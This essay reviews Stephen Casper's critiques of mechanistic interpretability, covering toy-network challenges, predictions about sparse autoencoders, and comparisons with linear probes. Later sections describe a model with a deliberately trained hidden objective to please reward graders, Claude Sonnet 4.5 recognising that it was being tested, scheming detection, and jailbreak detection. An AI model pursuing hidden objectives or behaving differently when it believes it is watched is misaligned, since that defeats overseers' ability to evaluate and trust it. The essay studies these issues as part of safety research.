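Casper's rule for the transformer combined inequalities containing squares and square roots with a remainder after division by eight. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network used two learned filters, each a pattern over the grid of possible pairs, and gave a pair the label 1 only if it passed both. Their test of this explanation, causal scrubbing, preserved about 94% of the network's labels. They argued that nobody could realistically recover Casper's rule from the network, because it had mostly memorized its training examples and filled the gaps from nearby ones instead of learning the rule.

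Casper therefore marked the challenge "solved*". He had asked for the rule and could have refused the prize without it, but he thought the explanation was too thorough to refuse. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't regard the missing rule as a failure, because they had wanted to know what the network was doing and didn't expect the original rule to help predict its behaviour.

*Thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2* offers a rival account of the same transformer. If the possible pairs are laid out in a grid and coloured red or blue by label, each row is either a single colour or changes colour once or twice. It argues that the network learns these patterns and builds each row by filling in stretches of colour from the ends. Four deliberately selected neurons, out of the network's 1,024, were enough to match 98.7% of its answers.

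The author admitted that this comparison left out some parts of the network and that nobody had independently validated the mechanism. The author also suggested that the accounts might be compatible, if the network paints the rows by a coherent method but finds the points where the colour changes by interpolating. Casper thought the two projects had produced "fairly different pictures for the same process". Both pictures fit the network's behaviour closely, so a high score on one test doesn't establish that an explanation is right.

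Casper took the transformer as a sign that many networks may just interpolate, and he thought streetlight work had encouraged the belief that they secretly learn neat programs. If many do just interpolate, researchers shouldn't expect to find something like the clock-face algorithm in most networks, or to learn much about the world by studying a network's internals. But one small network that Casper had trained on a deliberately irregular rule is weak evidence for this, especially since the image network did learn a neat solution. He acknowledged that both challenges were toy problems, and that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had solved them sooner and better than he expected.

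### Who supplies the hypotheses

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed about 24 working hours to find the basic solution to each challenge, and several more days for tests and writing. If effort grew in proportion to the number of neurons, a transformer with a million neurons would take them about twelve working years.

Casper expected this kind of difficulty. Before researchers can test whether a network is carrying out a particular algorithm, they have to propose the algorithm, which he thinks is much harder. He compares this to program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description or from examples of what the program should do. Program synthesis has long struggled with large problems. He argues that interpretability researchers have avoided the difficulty by choosing tasks simple enough for people to supply the hypotheses. He concluded that mechanistic interpretability could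 scale only if researchers automated hypothesis generation, and that nothing else in the field should be a priority for AI safety.

A commenter thought full automation was too strict a requirement, because human ideas are so useful. He asked only that human effort grow more slowly than any power of the network's size. If a network grew from a billion parameters to a trillion, effort proportional to the square root of its size would increase about 32 times, which fails this test, while effort proportional to the logarithm would increase by only a third.

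Casper wrote in 2023 that people in AI safety had discussed automation for years without doing significant work on it. Researchers have since automated much of the search for circuits, with algorithms that look for the parts of a model that matter most to a given task. By 2025 there were enough methods for an open competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The competition extended the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests for such methods. The benchmark's designers included indirect object identification and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and chose two question-answering tasks because researchers had studied those less. Choosing less-studied tasks partly addresses Casper's complaint about convenient targets.

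A circuit-finding algorithm produces only a list of parts and connections. The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* agreed that such a list isn't an explanation until someone explains what the parts mean and what passes between them. Casper considers this the hard step.

Language models now do some of this work. The AI agents that Tigges and colleagues used to describe single neurons nearly meet the commenter's condition, since describing more neurons mainly takes more computing. But a large collection of descriptions still isn't an algorithm. Researchers have also built natural language autoencoders, which put a model's internal activity into words, and auditing agents, which search models for hidden faults.

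Famous circuits are a poor test of such agents, because an agent that appears to discover one may only be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, including the numbers of individual attention heads, although it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood. A fairer test would use a network with no published explanation, like Casper's two networks when he published them.

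## Whether the research yields tools that beat simpler methods

Casper's fourth charge is that mechanistic interpretability hasn't produced competitive tools for finding or fixing faults in AI systems. He thinks an approach so central to people's plans for AI safety should have had some practical successes by 2023. He suspects that its methods may be badly suited to the job.

He also thinks researchers had rarely looked for such successes. In *Softmax Linear Units*, for example, Elhage and colleagues claimed to have trained a more interpretable network. They tested this by measuring how easily people could think of a hypothesis about a neuron from its dataset exemplars. Casper counts this as evidence from intuition, the lowest of his three grades. He thinks Wang and colleagues came closest to a practical test when they ablated their circuit for choosing names and GPT-2 small got worse at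 the task. He wishes the teams on his list had gone further, by debugging a model or planting a trojan in one.

### Six achievements

Casper asks readers to imagine hearing that researchers who study circuits had done six things:

- reverse-engineered an image generator and repurposed it so that people could control what it produced;
- found and ablated the neurons responsible for a network's biases and its weakness to manipulated inputs;
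- identified and labelled the kinds of input on which networks tend to fail;
- debugged a model well enough to greatly reduce its errors in a high-stakes setting;
- found hundreds of copy/paste attacks, in which pasting one picture into another makes a classifier mislabel it;
- rediscovered trojans in a network.

Casper asks readers how shocked and impressed they would be if mechanistic interpretability researchers achieved six results. Researchers using other methods had already achieved all six. Anyone who would celebrate these results only if they came from studying circuits is giving credit for difficulty, which Casper warns against in his parable of Alice and Bob.

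The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because Casper chose six successes from a large literature that he considers mostly unproductive and compared them with one young branch of that literature. But his list shows that such tasks were feasible, so circuits researchers could have attempted them and compared the results.

The other methods were also unreliable in a 2023 benchmark, where Casper and colleagues used 12 trojans to test nine tools that generate images to reveal what a network responds to. People tried to identify each trojan's trigger from these images in a multiple-choice test. A trigger may never appear in the dataset, in which case looking through the network's mistakes on ordinary images wouldn't reveal it. Three of the four versions of feature visualization did poorly, and even the better tools led people to the right answer less than half the time on average.

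Casper also doubts that interpretability can verify what a model will never do, because tiny changes to an input regularly make networks behave in unexpected ways. He adds that established methods for proving such guarantees haven't become standard engineering tools either.

### A debate about usefulness

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 discussion among Greenblatt, Nanda and Shlegeris, addressed the lack of useful tools. Greenblatt opened by saying that the research wasn't yet useful and that it explained little of what happens inside models in the cases that matter. He still thought it was a reasonable bet for some resources. He was willing to subsidize it before it could compete with other methods, as a government might support a new industry, as long as researchers eventually made the comparison.

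Nanda agreed that the research wasn't useful yet for anything outside interpretability. He hesitated to say it was very far from useful, because it's hard to predict how a new field will develop. He said networks could have turned out to be an incomprehensible mess, but researchers had found real structure in them. He wanted to investigate practical questions, such as why a model refuses a request or makes things up, and then use the answers to change its behaviour.

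The sceptics said they would be very impressed if any of these projects succeeded, but they wanted researchers to try simpler methods too. Someone might learn the same facts just by experimenting with the model.

The participants also discussed whether interpretability could show that a model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly pursuing goals its developers would reject. Scheming could be hidden in the parts of the model that a partial explanation leaves out. The sceptics thought even a complete explanation might not settle the matter if it were a huge program whose parts interacted in unforeseen ways. They thought it was easier to find evidence that a model is scheming, such as an input that leads it to try to take over.

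Testing the tools is also difficult. A scheming model that researchers create using only simple training methods may be much easier to catch than one that arose naturally. But if researchers can use any method, they can design the model to defeat the tools.

One participant suggested watching for neurons associated with deception while the model answered an innocent question. A sceptic replied that a linear probe would be more effective. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples of a model's internal activity, without needing to understand individual neurons or features. Another participant agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, but would have trusted an SAE feature somewhat more. The debate ended without a consensus.

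### Ten predictions and a score

On 5 May 2024 Casper gave a probability for each of ten possible results in Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, appeared later that month, and he scored it in *EIS XIII*.

| Possible result | Probability | Did it happen? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
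| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down to change the model's behaviour | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked example shows that SAEs could help with a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through an SAE beats standard low-cost methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| A model with its SAE in place loses abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
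| Researchers find and fix a new fault that wasn't in the SAE's training data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| The SAE detects unusual inputs because it reconstructs them badly | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Researchers train the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Researchers make arbitrary edits that they didn't choose to suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 |

A result that Casper gave probability *p* added 1 − *p* points to the paper's score if it happened and subtracted *p* points if it didn't. The total is therefore the number of results that happened minus the sum of the probabilities, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. The score measures whether the paper did more or less than Casper expected. If his probabilities were right, the average score over many such papers would be zero.

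The paper got a negative score even though Casper gave every result that happened a probability above 50% and every result that didn't a probability below 50%. The three results that happened added only 0.26 points, because he had been nearly sure of them. The seven that didn't happen subtracted a full point. He thought each was unlikely, but their probabilities add up to 1, so he expected about one of them to happen.

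Casper concluded that the paper had "underperformed expectations", but the score is weak evidence for this. If the results were independent, his own probabilities gave a one-in-three chance that none of the seven would happen. His better argument is that the three results he was confident about had all appeared in earlier research, and none could show that SAEs were competitive with other techniques.

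A commenter asked why the paper's experiments in changing the model's behaviour didn't count as practical. Casper criticised the choice of edits and said that Anthropic hadn't compared SAEs with any other way to make specific changes to a model, such as fine-tuning it or selecting its training data. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because training an SAE takes a lot of computing before anyone can make an edit, but he still thought a baseline was necessary.

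Traders on the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten results by late May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no". Three of the results had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the other seven. Researchers may still have achieved one or two of those.

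In October 2024 Casper made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This time he required every result to be competitive with suitable baselines. He put the chance of finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data at 60%, and the chance of each of the others at between 10% and 20%. The eight probabilities added up to 1.65.

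Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that his team would probably write a whole paper about any one of these successes. The next paper might also report negative results or a use not on the list. He therefore thought the probabilities should add up to well under 1, and recommended predicting what would happen by a fixed date.

Shah's objection shows a flaw in the scoring rule. A paper that achieved one of the eight results brilliantly would score 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, so a lab could raise its score by combining several papers into one. Casper thought his total was reasonable, but he conceded Shah's point and promised not to complain too much about a paper that did one thing really well.

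### Five tiers of rigour

In the same post, Casper sorted safety-oriented interpretability research into five tiers. In the lowest, pontification, researchers assert an interpretation without testing it. In the second, basic science, they use the interpretation to make a prediction and confirm it. In the third, streetlight and toy demos, they do a useful type of task, but only on toy problems or cases chosen because they are easy. The fourth, useful engineering, requires convincing evidence that interpretability does a useful task better than other machine-learning techniques. The fifth also requires evidence of a net safety benefit, since a useful tool might do more to make AI systems powerful than to make them safe.

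Casper thought the field had barely entered the fourth tier. His example was a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system. They extracted chess concepts from the network and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. Casper called the study perhaps the most impressive interpretability research to date. It offered a way to learn from a capable network but didn't involve finding or fixing a fault, so it addresses only part of his original complaint.

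Casper put work by Sam Marks and colleagues high in the third tier. They had used SAE features to remove a known gender bias from a small model. He admired the method because it didn't need labelled examples that separated gender from the property the model was supposed to detect. People debugging real models may not have such examples.

Casper expected more progress soon. Nanda had posted a forecasting question on whether SAEs would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. Forecasters gave this a 63% chance, which Casper thought was too low.

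### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison between SAEs and linear probes. The task was to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, even if the user had disguised the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

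The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar examples, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data. But the ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on those examples, and the best detector based on a single SAE feature did worse. Detectors that combined several features were nearly perfect on familiar data but also did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Retraining the SAEs on chat data helped, but the linear probe still did better.

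SAEs did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The researchers removed these differences before making the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. They thought they could probably have found the differences without SAEs by looking longer.

Marks, who works at Anthropic, argued that an SAE could divide a model's activity perfectly into concepts that people understand and still not beat a linear probe at this task. Another commenter pointed out that an SAE loses information because it reconstructs a model's activity imperfectly, while a linear probe is close to ideal for anyone who already has clean labelled examples. Both points weaken the case that SAEs find the wrong concepts, but the linear probe is still the better tool for an engineer who needs to detect harmful requests.

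In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks. They assembled 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They focused on four difficult situations where they thought SAEs might help: few training examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training data.

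Their main test imitated the choice an engineer would face. For each dataset, they trained detectors by five standard methods, chose the one that did best on separate validation data, and measured its performance on fresh test data. They then repeated the process with SAE-based detectors added to the options. Picking the best of many SAEs on the test data instead would have been cherry-picking and could have made SAEs look better than they were.

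With plenty of balanced data, this process selected an SAE for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. SAEs did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or unbalanced. Where labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, the validation data were unreliable, so the researchers compared one SAE-based detector with a standard linear probe. The SAE-based detector had no advantage when labels were wrong and often did worse when the test data differed.

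This is strong evidence against using current SAEs as general-purpose detectors, though it isn't fully independent of the other study, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Kantamneni and colleagues also mention an earlier success in which, with little labelled data, ablating SAE features beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns.

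Marks thinks interpretability is more promising when suitable labelled data don't exist, as in his own work on gender bias. Even there, researchers could later remove much of the bias with a simple baseline, deleting gendered words. Marks said this made him less confident that his method would work on harder problems, but he still thought it could solve some that almost no other technique could.

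### Nanda's change of view

Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research in response to its results. Nanda had several reasons for this besides the experiment on harmful requests, including failed attempts at other practical tasks and faults in the features themselves. He thought that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't have been so hard to find good uses for them.

Nanda told Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in July 2025 that he no longer expected mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineer AI models completely, but he hoped a partial understanding would be useful alongside other safety methods. Potts (2025) was more optimistic the following month in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writing that the field's success stories were increasing fast, although its researchers were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

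In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes an example that influenced him. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. By subtracting the difference, they could make the model less likely to recognise a test, which made the results more informative. Nanda says the field's more ambitious attempts at reverse engineering had been useless for this problem.

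He now wants researchers to choose a safety goal and find a measurable task that stands in for it. They can still follow their curiosity, but his team tries to check after about two weeks whether the work has produced anything true and useful. Casper asked for something similar in 2023.

Nanda still considers SAEs useful for suggesting explanations that researchers didn't expect, but says they lose to simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Other researchers had made a similar argument in June 2025. This argument would explain why SAEs did badly in the probing experiments, where researchers supplied both the concept and the labelled examples.

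### Searching for hidden faults

Audits are a better test of whether a tool can find something unexpected. In March 2025 Anthropic reported an auditing game in which investigators looked for a fault that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. Three of the four teams discovered this objective. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, and between them they used methods including SAEs, searches of the data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not discover the objective.

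The game showed that SAEs could contribute to a realistic investigation, but not that the teams needed them, because the successful teams also had the training data. Marks, who helped run the game, later said that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, had proved a good baseline. It could search the training data without access to the model's internals. He concluded that training data were easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realized.

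AuditBench, published in February 2026, compared auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours. Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did best overall. This supports Casper's criticism on the kind of task he cares about most.

Anthropic had better results in 2026 with natural language autoencoders, which beat baselines on an auditing benchmark. This result is much nearer to Casper's fourth tier than a demonstration like Golden Gate Claude, because the benchmark compares how well different methods find faults. Anthropic also used the autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which shows that they were practical enough to use on a commercial model, but nobody had a complete list of that model's faults to check how many they missed. The autoencoders describe what a model represents without working out the circuits that produce its behaviour, so their success is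 better evidence for looking inside models than for reverse-engineering them circuit by circuit.
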